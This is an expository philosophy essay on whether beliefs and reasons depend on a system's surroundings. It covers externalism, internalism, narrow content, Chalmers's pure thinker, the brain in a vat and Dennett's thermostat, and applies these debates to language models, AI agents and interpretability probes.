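# Whether a system needs an environment to have beliefs and reasons

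## What it means to credit a system with beliefs and reasons

In the philosophy of mind, a belief is the state of taking something to be true, and a desire is the state of wanting something to be true. People routinely explain one another's behaviour by citing beliefs and desires, and they readily do the same for dogs, chess programs and, lately, chatbots. Philosophers disagree about what a system must be like for such explanations to be true of it. Some hold that the right inner organisation is enough, while others hold that beliefs depend on a system's surroundings. Donald Davidson, for example, argued that a creature with no history of contact with the world would have no thoughts at all. The disagreement now bears on language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn mostly from text.

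### Beliefs, desires and reasons

Beliefs and desires are intentional states, which means that they are about something, not that they are deliberate. Franz Brentano introduced the idea of intentionality into philosophy in the late nineteenth century, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* defines it as the power of minds to be about, or to represent, things, properties and states of affairs. An intentional state's content is what it is about. One person may believe that the boiler is on while another hopes so and a third fears so; they have different attitudes to the same content. In the terms used by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, a belief is true if it fits the world, whereas a desire is satisfied if the world comes to fit it.

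Suppose that Ana takes an umbrella to work. She believes that it will rain and that an umbrella keeps the rain off, and she wants to stay dry. Together, these beliefs and this desire make taking the umbrella reasonable. If she lacked any one of them, the action would no longer make sense. Someone who expects rain but enjoys getting wet, for example, would leave the umbrella at home. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) uses the umbrella example in a standard objection to defining a belief by the behaviour that goes with it, which is that no behaviour goes with the belief in rain alone.

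Ana also has a reason for what she does, but "reason" can mean two things. A motivating reason is the consideration an agent acts on, even if it is a bad one. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an action or a belief, whether or not anyone acts on it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016), a finance minister introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a normative reason for it and may also be the minister's motivating reason. A corrupt minister might introduce the same tax because her husband sells low-sugar drinks. That would be her motivating reason, but it is not a normative reason for her, as minister, to introduce the tax.

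Othello is a harder case. He kills Desdemona for her supposed infidelity, although she has been faithful. The supposed infidelity is what motivates him, but the fact that he believes in it explains the killing. Philosophers once commonly held that motivating reasons are mental states. Most now reject this, partly because Othello, as he deliberates, thinks about what he believes Desdemona has done and hardly at all about his own beliefs. If they are right, acting for a reason means acting in light of how one takes the world to be, so the explanation already includes the agent's surroundings, if only as the agent pictures them.

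A consideration can also fit an action without being the agent's reason for it. Someone who hoovers early in the morning may know both that there will be no time later and that the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour, but act on only one of these considerations. Davidson made this point central to his argument that the reasons for which people act cause their actions, because fit alone would not identify which consideration the person acted on.

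### Why almost any behaviour can look rational

Beliefs and desires lead to action only jointly, so an interpreter who sees only the action can explain it with different pairs of belief and desire. Suppose Ana leaves her umbrella at home. She may expect sunshine and want to stay dry, expect rain and want to get wet, or expect rain and want to stay dry but think the umbrella is broken. If both the belief and the desire can vary freely, an interpreter can find a pair to fit any behaviour, including that of things that do nothing.

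Daniel Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, raised this difficulty against his own theory. He described a method of prediction he called the intentional stance. One treats an object as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its place in the world and its purpose, and predicts that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs. For Dennett, any system whose behaviour can be predicted reliably and extensively this way is a believer in the fullest sense. His theory is a form of interpretationism, the view that to have beliefs and desires is to be a system whose behaviour is best understood by ascribing them to it.

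In "True Believers", Daniel Dennett considers the lectern in front of him. One could say that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does. If predicting a thing's behaviour correctly in this way were enough to show that it has beliefs, everything would have them.

Dennett answers that the intentional stance adds nothing in the lectern's case, because everyone already knew what the lectern would do and the interpreter chose the belief and the desire to fit. But with people, animals and chess computers, the stance often yields predictions that no other practical method can supply. In his view, we are free to choose whether to adopt the stance, but whether it works is an objective matter.

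The answer is good as far as it goes, but moving the lectern makes the point clearer. If someone pushes it into the corridor, it should resist or try to get back, according to the original interpretation. Instead it stays there, and the interpreter has to credit it with a new desire to be in the corridor. Nothing the lectern does in any circumstances could count against this method. Ascriptions to Ana could turn out to be wrong, because a change in the forecast ought to change what she carries.

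Varied circumstances help an interpreter in a second way. An earlier paper, *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971), considers a mouse that can see a cat waiting at one hole and cheese at another. We know which way the mouse will go because we can see what it can see and have a fair idea of what mice need. Dennett accepted that ascriptions of belief and desire depend on each other circularly. For unfamiliar creatures on a distant planet, he allowed only three things outside this circle to anchor the ascriptions: what the creatures need to survive, the regularities in their behaviour, and the assumption that natural selection has designed them well. What a creature needs depends on the dangers and resources around it, so an interpreter who knew nothing of those would have little basis for ascribing beliefs and desires to it.

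### Twin Earth

So far the surroundings have served as a source of clues. A thought experiment in Hilary Putnam's *Meaning and Reference* (1973) suggests that they do more. Putnam imagines a planet, Twin Earth, that is almost exactly like Earth, down to inhabitants who speak English. But the liquid in its lakes and rain is a compound he calls XYZ instead of H₂O. At normal temperatures and pressures, nobody can tell the two liquids apart. Visitors from Earth would at first suppose that "water" means the same on both planets. After discovering the chemistry, they would report that on Twin Earth the word means XYZ.

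Putnam next considers the year 1750, when nobody on either planet knows the chemistry. Oscar₁ lives on Earth, and Oscar₂, his exact duplicate in appearance, feelings and inner monologue, lives on Twin Earth. Oscar₁'s word "water" applies to H₂O and Oscar₂'s applies to XYZ, although nothing in either man's head reflects the difference and their scientists won't discover it for about fifty years. Putnam concludes that a speaker's psychological state does not by itself determine what the speaker's word applies to.

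On Putnam's account, "water" already excluded XYZ in 1750, so later chemistry did not narrow the word's meaning. Someone who points at a glass and says "this is water" means by "water" whatever is the same liquid as the one in the glass, assuming that other speakers call that liquid "water" too. People have to investigate whether two samples are the same liquid, and they can get it wrong, as an Earthling of 1750 would have by calling a flask of XYZ "water". Putnam also uses himself as an example. He cannot tell an elm from a beech, and his concepts of the two are exactly alike, but he still means elms when he says "elm" because some people in his community can tell the trees apart.

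Putnam's argument is about words, and he even invites his readers to suppose that the two Oscars have the same beliefs. Colin McGinn and Tyler Burge extended the argument to beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About the Mind* reconstructs this extension roughly as follows. We report beliefs with a "that" clause, as in "Oscar believes that water is wet", and the sentence after "that" gives the belief's content. If this sentence has different meanings on the two planets, the contents differ. Beliefs with different contents are different beliefs, so the Oscars believe different things even though they are alike on the inside.

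The general conclusion is externalism, the view that the content of at least some intentional states depends on things outside the system. Burge argued for it using social practice instead of chemistry. A man who thinks he has arthritis in his thigh has a false belief about arthritis, because the doctors around him use the word only for a disease of the joints. If the same man, unchanged inside, lived among doctors who used the word more widely, he would have a true belief about a different condition.

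Some philosophers reject the step to belief. Tim Crane argued that the man in Burge's example has the same dispositions in both settings, so there is no reason to credit him with two different concepts. Paul Boghossian imagined Dry Earth, a planet whose inhabitants are our duplicates but only seem to see a clear liquid in their lakes and taps, and argued that externalists must say implausible things about what these people think. Others grant that the Oscars differ in one kind of content but hold that they also share another kind, narrow content, which is fixed wholly by what is inside them.

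Even if the argument is sound, it doesn't show whether a system without suitable surroundings would have any beliefs, because both Oscars are thinkers from the start. It also leaves unclear whether Oscar₁'s past or present contact with H₂O fixes what he thinks about, because he has always lived among it.

### What "depends on the environment" can mean

The question of whether belief depends on the environment needs to be more definite. It may be about how we find out what a system believes. Belief depends evidentially on the environment when an interpreter needs facts about the environment to tell what a system believes, as we need to know about the cat and the cheese before we can say what the mouse believes. The belief could still be wholly inside the mouse, just as a fever is in the patient even if a doctor needs a thermometer to detect it.

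Constitutive dependence is a stronger relation. Without the right environment, the system does not have the belief in question, or has no beliefs at all. Davidson compared this to sunburn. A burn is sunburn only if the sun caused it, so an indistinguishable burn from another source is not sunburn. The sunburn is still on the skin, and likewise externalists need not say that beliefs are located outside the head. Byrne's *Interpretivism* quotes a remark in which David Lewis distinguishes constitution from evidence. Lewis asked "how do the facts determine these facts?", meaning the facts about a man's beliefs and desires, and not how we could determine them.

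Interpretationists tie what a system believes to what a well-placed interpreter would say it believes. Byrne examines a strict version, on which someone believes something if and only if a suitably informed ideal interpreter would ascribe that belief to them. He points out that even if this were true, it would not show that the interpreter's verdicts make the beliefs what they are.

Constitutive dependence can concern which beliefs a system has or whether it has any. The Twin Earth thought experiment concerns the first. Davidson's demand for a history of contact with the environment concerns the second, which matters much more for a machine because a machine without that history might have no beliefs, rather than beliefs with odd or impoverished contents.

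An externalist about content still has to say what content explains about behaviour. Both Oscars reach for a glass with the same arm movement, and if matching inner states cause both movements, it is hard to see what the difference between water and XYZ contributes. Similarly, people say that a mosquito bite caused a swelling, but a mark counts as a mosquito bite because of where it came from, and the irritation under the skin seems to cause the swelling. Fred Dretske replied that content that depends on things outside the head can explain how an inner state acquired the function of producing that movement.

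Two further distinctions apply to all of these questions. Embedding is a system's actual links to its surroundings, past or present. A footprint is embedded because a particular boot made it, but it cannot adjust to anything. Responsiveness is a system's disposition to change its states and behaviour appropriately when its surroundings or its evidence change. A working smoke alarm has a little responsiveness even while sealed in its box, before it has been exposed to any smoke.

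Dependence may also be causal or non-causal. Frost causes a pipe to burst by acting on it. A woman's becoming a widow depends non-causally on her husband's death, because she becomes one the moment he dies, however far away he is, without anything passing from him to her. Constitutive dependence can include a causal condition, since a burn is a sunburn only if the sun caused it. Pointing out that causes are involved is therefore not enough to refute a claim about what makes something a belief.

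### Language models and AI agents

A language model is an artificial neural network, a large arrangement of simple units with a numerical weight on each connection between them. What goes in is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. What comes out is a probability for each token in a fixed vocabulary, given the tokens so far:

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

In an example from *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026), a model given "To be or not to" might assign the highest probability to "be". A program uses these probabilities to choose a token, adds it to the end and feeds the longer sequence back in. Repeating this a few hundred times produces a page of prose. Many current models also accept images in numerical form.

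Developers set the weights in two stages. During pretraining, the network predicts the next token in a body of text and code, often trillions of words long, while an algorithm keeps adjusting the weights to reduce the error. The resulting network continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Posttraining then adjusts the weights using sample conversations and human rankings of alternative answers. The most advanced models also learn at this stage to write out intermediate steps before they answer. Millière and Buckner warn against concluding from pretraining that such a model only predicts tokens. The training objective shaped the network, but it does not fully describe what the trained network does.

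An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. Suppose a user asks one to find out why a website has stopped working. The model still produces only tokens, but some of them form a command, such as one to open a log file or restart a server. Ordinary software carries out the command, which can change something outside the model, and adds the result to the input. The model then runs again on the longer sequence. Its weights usually stay fixed during the task, so the agent keeps what it learns about the server in the growing text, or in notes that it saves to a file and rereads later.

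## The view that inner organisation is enough

Internalism is the view that what a system thinks depends only on what is inside it. Extreme internalists, such as Tim Crane and Gabriel Segal, apply this to all content. Moderate internalists apply it only to narrow content, the kind that the two Oscars share. They can add that inner organisation alone makes Oscar₁ a thinker.

### What mental processes can act on

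The classic argument is in Jerry Fodor's *Methodological Solipsism Considered as a Research Strategy in Cognitive Psychology* (1980). Fodor assumed that the mind is a kind of computer. Computers work on symbols by their shape and not by what they stand for, so a calculator adds a column of figures in the same way whether they are prices or temperatures. Fodor's formality condition is the corresponding claim that mental processes can respond only to the form of inner representations, not to whether they are true or what they refer to. The senses supply these representations, but the same thoughts would follow if a demon supplied them instead.

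Psychologists who accept this condition classify mental states by their inner role and ignore whether anything outside matches them. Fodor called this policy methodological solipsism, a term he borrowed from Putnam. Methodological solipsists believe that psychologists can work as if nothing existed outside their own minds, without having to believe, as solipsists do, that this is true.

Fodor's example was a program by the computer scientist Terry Winograd. It could follow instructions to arrange imaginary blocks, plan how to reach a given arrangement and discuss in rough English what it had done. Winograd had set up its memory as it would have been if the blocks were real. Fodor described the program as a computer that dreams it is a robot, and concluded that all its beliefs were false and that this made no difference to how it worked.

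He also argued that explanations of behaviour need only the agent's own view of things. Oedipus wants to marry Jocasta, not knowing that she is his mother. He courts her because he thinks of her as Jocasta, and he would act very differently if he thought of her as his mother. To predict what he will do, we need to know how he represents her, and knowing who she really is does not help. The same holds for following rules. A driver may try to brake whenever the light is red, but she can only do this by braking whenever she believes it is red.

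These arguments support a policy for psychologists. They don't show that a system could have beliefs without any surroundings, and Fodor did not claim that they did. He denied that a machine that prints "Robin Roberts won 28" in answer to a question about baseball thereby refers to Roberts, a pitcher. When Fodor has that thought, it is about Roberts, presumably because of how he and Roberts are causally situated in the world.

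This concession is hard to reconcile with what he said about the blocks program. A belief is false only if it has content that doesn't match the world. If the program's symbols are not about blocks, it has no beliefs about blocks, true or false. Formal processing explains how one symbol leads to the next, but something else has to give the symbols meaning.

Fodor accepted that a science could in principle study how thoughts connect to their objects, but he doubted that we would ever have one. It would need laws linking thinkers to the things they think about, and those laws would have to use scientific descriptions of those things, such as "sodium chloride" for salt. Psychologists would therefore have to wait for chemistry and every other science to be finished, because people can think about anything. This seems too pessimistic, since naturalists explained the shapes of birds' beaks by the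 seeds the birds ate without waiting for a chemistry of seeds.

### Narrow content

Narrow content is content that any exact duplicate of the thinker must share, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content*. Fodor argued in 1987 that psychologists need such content because beliefs cause behaviour through their content, and causes of behaviour must be inside the agent. An astronaut who lifts a hundred-kilogram weight on the Moon is not necessarily stronger than someone who can't lift it on Earth. To compare their strength, we have to put them in the same place. Compared in the same place, the two Oscars have the same causal powers, so they should share whatever content explains what they do.

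Burge replied that scientists often classify causes by their normal surroundings. A heart and an organ for pumping waste are different kinds of organ, even if a surgeon could swap one for the other. By 1995, Fodor himself had given up the idea that narrow content is important for psychology.

Stephen White and Fodor proposed an account of what narrow content could be. On their account, it is a function, in the mathematical sense of a rule that takes an input and returns an output. The input is an environment and the output is an ordinary content, which settles when the thought is true:

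narrow content: environment → truth conditions

Suppose that Oscar looks at a beaker of clear liquid and thinks "that beaker contains water". Whether his thought is true depends on where he acquired his concept of water and on what is in the beaker:

| Where Oscar acquired the concept | Beaker holds H₂O | Beaker holds XYZ | Beaker holds sulphuric acid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | true | false | false |
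| Twin Earth | false | true | false |

Each row of the table gives the thought's truth conditions in one environment. The narrow content is the whole table, covering every possible environment. The two Oscars share the table, but they live in different environments, so a different row applies to each.

If narrow content is a function from environments to thoughts, internalists can say precisely what duplicates share. But we cannot express narrow content in English, because English words such as "water" already have their ordinary contents. The function also gives no truth conditions until we specify an environment, so a system that had never had an environment would have the function but no thoughts.

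One repair uses Robert Stalnaker's idea of the diagonal proposition. We ask of each possible situation whether the thought would be true if the thinker had formed it there, rather than fixing the environment first. Oscar's thought is then true in any situation where the beaker holds the same stuff as the lakes and rain from which he acquired his concept. This is a real truth condition, and both Oscars share it. However, it covers only situations that contain a thinker with that thought, and philosophers disagree about what has to stay the same for it to count as that thought.

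Juhani Yli-Vakkuri and John Hawthorne raised a more general objection in 2018. They imagined Mirror Man, whose brain is perfectly symmetrical. Each half contains the thought "Kit is human". In the left half, "Kit" refers to a person standing on his left, and in the right half it refers to a wax replica on his right. The two thoughts are alike in every internal respect, so they must have the same narrow content. Yet one is true and the other false, even though the same man has both at once. Some defenders of narrow content reply that the halves are really two thinkers. Others let a thought's content depend on which particular thought it is, and give up the claim that exact duplicates must share all their contents.

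### Chalmers's pure thinker

A more direct way to defend internalism is to describe a thinker that has no contact with the world and ask what is wrong with the description. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, David Chalmers (2024) argues against the thesis that anything that thinks must at some time have been able to sense. He defines a pure thinker as a being that thinks but has never had any senses, including bodily ones, and has no mental imagery. The eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna imagined a similar case, a man created floating in empty space who perceives nothing but still affirms that he exists. Unlike a pure thinker, this man has working senses that he is not using.

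Chalmers knows of no human example of thought without senses, and he thinks that a person born without any senses would very likely never learn to think. But his claim is about what is possible for any kind of being, not only humans. Even Aquinas, who traced human thought to the senses, believed that angels think without them.

Chalmers says we can apparently conceive of a system with no senses that judges that one plus one is two and proves that there are infinitely many primes. If we can conceive of something, he argues, we should accept that it is possible unless there is a specific reason not to. He looks for such a reason in five theories, which tie thought to sensory experience, the environment, external tools, the body and physical action. In each case, he thinks the evidence supports the theory for some thoughts but not all.

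Externalism is more plausible for some concepts than for others. The same is true of the theory that concepts consist partly of sensory representations, which is plausible for the concept of red but much less so for the concept of two. Putnam made a good case that nobody can have the concept of water without suitable links to an environment, but it is hard even to describe a Twin Earth for the number two. Burge's cases suggest that someone can have almost any concept, including that of two, by relying on other speakers. But they do not show that a thinker who relies on nobody needs links to an environment to think that two and two make four.

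Chalmers credits a pure thinker with logical concepts as well as numerical ones, and with the concepts of a self, an object, a cause and a law. It could think that something causes its thoughts, or that three unknown quantities are related by a certain law. If it could also introspect, it might develop a small science of its own thinking. But it could not fully grasp what red or pain is, or think of something it perceives as "this". It also could not think of Barack Obama or water as we do, though it might describe them as whatever has certain features. Its picture of the world would be almost entirely structural, like a set of equations with undefined variables.

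What gives these structural concepts their content? Chalmers's answer is their role in inference. In a 2021 lecture, Chalmers, in *Inferentialism, Australian-Style*, explains how inference could do this, and a logical concept makes the clearest example. Suppose that a system joins sentences with a symbol ★ and reliably makes three inferences:

- from P and Q, it infers P ★ Q
- from P ★ Q, it infers P
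- from P ★ Q, it infers Q

On Chalmers's proposal, ★ has whatever content makes these inferences preserve truth in every possible situation. For the inference from P and Q to P ★ Q to preserve truth, P ★ Q has to be true whenever P and Q are both true. For the inferences from P ★ Q to P and from P ★ Q to Q to preserve truth, it has to be false whenever either of them is false. That covers every case, so ★ means "and". We get this truth condition without looking outside the system.

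Other philosophers, including Ned Block, have treated a concept's inner role as a kind of content separate from its truth conditions. Chalmers rejects this separation, and his case for pure thinkers depends on rejecting it. If a pure thinker's states had inner roles but no truth conditions, it could not be right about the number of primes.

Not every inference can count towards a concept's meaning. People may infer that a bachelor is untidy, but untidiness is not part of what "bachelor" means. Chalmers therefore counts only inferences that a thinker could justify without relying on experience. This may be circular, because whether an inference is of that kind seems to depend on what its concepts mean. He considers this the most serious objection to his account. He suggests we might instead identify the right inferences psychologically, for example as those a thinker finds compelling without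 relying on anything else, but he presents this as an unfinished project.

Another difficulty is that inference leads from one thought to another, while truth depends on how thoughts relate to the world. Chalmers therefore divides concepts into two tiers. Basic concepts get their content in some way other than inference, and inference builds the rest on top of them. In humans, many of the basic concepts come from experience, and a pure thinker mostly lacks these.

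The gap matters even for arithmetic. Saul Kripke pointed out that a person's dispositions to add are finite. They fit addition, but they fit a deviant rule equally well. This rule gives the same answers as addition for every sum the person could work out, but different answers for larger numbers. Chalmers replies that we can define addition using the concept of a successor, the next number after a given one. This works if "successor" already has a definite content. Something has to supply that content, whether in a human or a pure thinker, and Chalmers admits that he is unsure how basic concepts get their content.

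The pure thinker therefore mainly shows that externalists have not ruled out the view that inner organisation is enough. It gives less support to the view itself. Arguments from water and arthritis do not apply to thoughts about logic and number, so anyone who thinks that these thoughts also need an environment has to give a different argument. But imagining a pure thinker so easily may mislead us. We describe it in our own words, as judging that one plus one is two, and so assume that its states could mean that, which is the point in dispute. Chalmers himself calls his arguments far from conclusive.

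### The brain in a vat

Suppose surgeons remove Ana's brain one night, keep it alive in a vat and connect it to a computer. The computer sends the signals that her eyes, ears and skin would have sent, and adjusts them to the movements she tries to make. In the morning, she seems to see rain and to reach for her umbrella. Her belief that it is raining may well be false, but there is little reason to deny that it is a belief about rain.

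Most externalists can agree. If someone took Oscar₁ to Twin Earth overnight, he would still be thinking about H₂O the next day, because the environment in which he acquired his concepts matters as well as the one he is in. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his thoughts would plausibly come to be about XYZ if he stayed, without his noticing. Ana's thoughts about rain might likewise eventually come to be about whatever in the computer produces the appearance of rain. Her case is a problem only for those who hold that thinking about something requires present contact with it.

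A brain that has never been in a body is a much harder case. Putnam discussed such brains in 1981. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Brains in a Vat* describes a version in which the brains have always been in vats and came to be there by pure chance, so what the computer feeds them doesn't derive from any scientist's thoughts about vats or trees. Life seems to them just as it does to us.

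In *Brains in a vat*, Putnam argues that such a brain could not think about vats. He imagines a planet whose people have never seen or imagined a tree. A passing spaceship drops a picture of one, and the people wonder what it shows. One of them may form a mental image exactly like our image of a tree, but it does not represent a tree for him. Putnam holds that likeness is not enough for an image or a word to refer to something, and that a suitable causal connection is also needed. The brain's word "vat" has no such connection to vats, so it cannot refer to them. At most, it refers to something in the simulation or to the processes that produce it.

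Putnam used this to argue against scepticism: a brain that has always been in a vat cannot think about vats, but I can, so I am not such a brain. A common objection is that, if reference depends on causes I can't check, I don't know what my own words mean and so can't be sure that I can think about vats. Ludwig (1992), in *Brains in a Vat, Subjectivity, and the Causal Theory of Reference*, defends Putnam against this objection but criticises Putnam's argument for a causal theory of reference. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument* concludes that it is still far from clear what the argument proves. But only the claim about the brain matters to whether thought depends on surroundings, and that claim can be true even if Putnam has not refuted the sceptic.

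In reply, the internalists Terence Horgan, John Tienson and George Graham imagine that aliens build an exact copy of your brain and connect it to a computer that keeps it like yours for a long time. They find it plausible that the copy would have the same experiences as you, and that many of its thoughts would therefore have the same content. Their argument needs two controversial premises, that experience depends only on what is inside and that experience by itself gives some thoughts their content. Some philosophers reject the first because they hold that even experience depends on surroundings. The copy also has no past of its own, much like Swampman, Davidson's imaginary duplicate of a man, so those who hold that thought requires a history will deny that it thinks.

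Another reply, which does not rely on experience, is that even if the brain can't think about vats as vats, it might still wonder what causes its thoughts. If Chalmers is right that the concept of a cause needs no link to an environment, this thought is about the actual computer, even though the brain has no word for computers. Putnam's argument would then limit what the brain can think about and how, but would not show that it cannot think. He would need a further argument to show that "cause" needs a link to an environment, as "vat" does and "and" does not.

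A brain in a vat has surroundings, however strange. The computer sends it signals and responds to what it does, and the brain may respond sensibly to the evidence it gets. The example can therefore test which surroundings a thinker needs, but testing whether it needs any requires something like the pure thinker.

### Reading a machine's beliefs from its internals

Engineers can inspect an artificial neural network far more completely than a brain. If content were wholly internal, they should in principle be able to work out what the network believes from its internal workings alone. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) sets the goal of building a "thought logger", a program that lists another system's beliefs, goals and similar states as they change. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, 80% confidence that a certain queen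 move will win, and then the goal of making that move.

Existing methods achieve parts of this. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play the board game Othello. They then trained probes, simple programs that use the network's inner activity to detect features of the board, such as whether a black piece was on a particular square. When they altered the activity so that it corresponded to a white piece, the network made moves better suited to a white piece. The probes' only input was the network's inner activity, but to train them the researchers had to know what was on the board. Chalmers notes that this kind of knowledge is much harder to get outside artificial settings such as Othello.

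In the Othello experiment, the researchers needed outside facts as evidence. If externalism is true, such facts also help determine what a system believes. For example, if a system represents water only because it has a suitable causal connection to water, two networks with identical weights and activations could believe different things. Even a complete description of a network's internals would not be enough to determine what it believes, and an interpreter would also need to know about its environment.

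Chalmers offers two ways round this. The first is to give the interpreter facts about the environment along with facts about the network. He points out that we may not know in advance which facts to include or how to describe them, and that some may be unknown. The second is to log only narrow content, which he thinks all mental states have and may be enough for many purposes. As a compromise, he suggests using facts about the environment where they are available, and elsewhere using descriptions such as "the clear liquid around here" in place of "water".

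How much a narrow log leaves out depends on what its reader needs to know. Suppose two copies of an AI agent run identical waterworks in different towns and are in the same internal state. A narrow log would show that each intends to open the main valve at its own plant. An engineer could use this to explain the command each copy sends and to see that something is about to go wrong. To know which town will flood, the engineer would also need to know where each copy is running. This is usually easy to find out, so in such cases externalism only adds a step to the engineer's work.

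Finding out what a network's more abstract states are about could be much harder, since the relevant environment may include everything that shaped its training. A narrow log would make that search unnecessary, but only if narrow content can be defended against objections such as Mirror Man. Both approaches depend on the network having contents to report. If a system needs a certain kind of history to think at all, a log could attribute sensible beliefs to a machine that has none.

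## The view that beliefs depend on how tightly a system fits its surroundings

Dennett's working rule for taking the intentional stance is to ascribe to a system a belief in every truth that is relevant to its interests and that its experience so far has made available. If a man was awake and watching while someone loaded a gun, we hardly believe him when he says he didn't know it was loaded. But nobody expects him to know the ratio of people in glasses to people in trousers in the room, because it doesn't interest him.

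False beliefs need a special explanation, which usually involves true beliefs. Someone may wrongly believe a rumour because he rightly believes that Jones told it to him, that Jones is clever and that Jones did not mean to deceive him. In the account so far, the surroundings only help an interpreter find out what a system believes. Dennett uses a thermostat to argue that a system's connections with its surroundings also help determine what its states are about.

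### The thermostat

A thermostat turns a boiler on when a room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. We could say that it believes the room is too cold, wants it warmer and believes that the boiler will warm it. Dennett at first grants it about half a dozen such beliefs, but then removes most of their content because the thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler. If an engineer connected the same control mechanism to a different sensor and switch, it could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. By itself, the thermostat's state could mean at most that something is too high or too low, and that a certain action will correct it.

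Dennett then imagines improving the device. He gives it an eye that can pick out people who are huddled and shivering, and an ear so that they can tell it how cold they are. He adds some geography, so that if it learns it is in Winnipeg in December, it can work out that it is probably somewhere cold. He also has it choose the fuel, buy it from the cheapest reliable dealer and check the weather stripping.

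These additions make the inside of the device far more complicated, since an all-purpose visual system is much more than a detector of shivering. They also give each belief-like state more work, because the device can now reach it from many other states and draw many further conclusions from it. At the same time, there are fewer and fewer places where the device could do its job:

| What the device has | Where it would work |
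|---|---|
| One sensor and one switch | Anywhere with a quantity to keep steady, such as a room, a tank or a train |
| An eye for shivering and an ear for complaints | Places whose occupants shiver and complain when they are cold |
| Some geography | Such places on a planet where Winnipeg is cold in December |
| The ability to buy fuel and check for draughts | Such places that also have fuel dealers, prices and draughty doors |

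As the range of possible settings shrinks, the device's states could be about fewer things. Eventually, only one interpretation is left in practice, although others always remain possible in principle. Dennett cites the computer scientist John McCarthy's comparison with code-breaking. The longer an enciphered text is, the less likely it is that two unrelated decipherings will both make sense of it.

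Dennett describes the result as a "two-way constraint of growing specificity" between the device and its environment. If we hold the device in one state, it needs a very specific environment to work properly. If we leave it free to change and put it in a new environment, its sensors detect the difference and drive it into a new state that suits that environment. The simple thermostat, by contrast, works just as well on a tank as in a room, and nothing in it registers being moved from one to the other.

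These two constraints are compatible. A system can fit its environment closely and still adjust well enough to live in many others, because the close fit belongs to the system in a particular state. A woman who believes that she is in Winnipeg in December would manage badly in Cairo for as long as she believed it, but she would soon stop believing it, so she can live in either city.

### Which boiler a belief is about

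Even a perfect fit doesn't settle which particular object a state is about. The improved device may be so well suited to heating a house that its states could not be about tanks or trains, but it would suit an identical house next door equally well. Dennett says the simple thermostat's state is about the boiler to which the thermostat is attached. Likewise, he says, when you believe that the boiler is on, your belief is about the boiler in your own cellar and not its double on Twin Earth, although you wouldn't notice if someone swapped you with your double there. To complete the interpretation, we need facts about how you are actually embedded in the world.

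Responsiveness, with the inner complexity it requires, therefore limits the kinds of thing a state could be about, and embedding determines which particular things it is about. What the state is about depends constitutively on embedding, because if the thermostat were attached to another boiler, its state would be about that one.

A device can have one link to its surroundings or thousands, and it can adjust to one kind of change or many. On Dennett's account, the improved device's states might already be about heating before anyone unpacks it, because it could not usefully control anything else. But they could not be about a particular boiler until someone attached the device to one.

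Dennett sees no single point that separates simple thermostats from systems that really represent the world. He thinks a thermostat and a person differ only in degree, though the difference is very large. A tank of water can replace the thermostat's usual surroundings as its Twin Earth. A person's Twin Earth would have to be almost an exact replica of Earth, because otherwise the person would change state dramatically on arrival.

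### The coin-detector that moved to Panama

If a device has few connections to its surroundings, a change in its use can change what its states mean without changing the device. Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, describes the quarter detector in an American drinks machine. A quarter puts the detector into a state he calls Q. Some slugs, which are worthless metal discs, also put it into Q. We call these cases mistakes, but we could equally describe the device as a detector of quarters-or-slugs that never errs. It is a detector of quarters only because of the purposes of the people who design, own and use it.

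Suppose that someone installs the detector in a drinks machine in Panama. Standard vending machines cannot distinguish US quarters from the quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984, which American mints struck from the same metal stock. The detector's job is now to accept quarter-balboas, and a US quarter counts as a slug. Acceptances that were correct are now mistakes, and vice versa, although nothing inside the detector has changed.

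Following the philosopher Ruth Millikan, Dennett says that the meaning of the detector's first acceptance in Panama depends on how the detector got there. If the local holder of the Pepsi-Cola franchise chose it because it can recognise quarter-balboas, that acceptance is already correct. If it arrived by accident, that acceptance means nothing, and the detector's states acquire their new meaning once someone sees that it is useful and puts it to work. The detector's embedding in its surroundings therefore includes what people use it for as well as where it is.

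Most philosophers would accept that there need be no fact about exactly what a coin-detector's state means, since its meaning comes from its users. Dennett makes the controversial claim that the same holds for our beliefs. He imagines taking a man called Jones to a planet where animals called schmorses look just like horses. Jones sees a schmorse, and many philosophers think there must be a fact about whether he wrongly believes it is a horse or rightly believes it is a schmorse. Dennett thinks there need be no more of a fact about what Jones believes than about what the detector's state means.

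To support this, he imagines that you build a robot to keep your hibernating body safe until the year 2401. It has to find energy, avoid dangers and make its own plans, and another robot might persuade it to abandon you. He argues that if the robot's states have only borrowed meaning because you built it for a purpose, then so do ours, because natural selection built us, in effect, as survival machines for our genes. The comparison is a good reason not to deny a machine beliefs merely because someone designed it, but a weaker reason to think that the meaning of our thoughts is as unsettled as that of the coin detector's states, since we and the robot have far more connections with the world than the detector has.

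### Bennett's unity condition

In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Jonathan Bennett (1993) objects to the use of such simple devices. He agrees that an animal's relations to its environment help determine what it believes, and are not merely our evidence for it. But he thinks Dennett needs a firmer rule about when we may speak of beliefs. His rule, the unity condition, is that we may ascribe beliefs and desires only if doing so brings together episodes that no single mechanical explanation would.

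A sea creature might wave its tentacles and bring them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. One kind of stimulus produces one kind of movement, so talk of what the creature wants or thinks adds nothing. Another animal might get food by running, swimming, climbing and killing, prompted sometimes by a smell and sometimes by a sound. Each episode has its own physical explanation, but in every one the animal is in a situation where it can get food, and it moves in a way that gets it. We cannot describe this pattern without mentioning food, which is why we may credit the animal with wanting food and thinking that its movements will get it.

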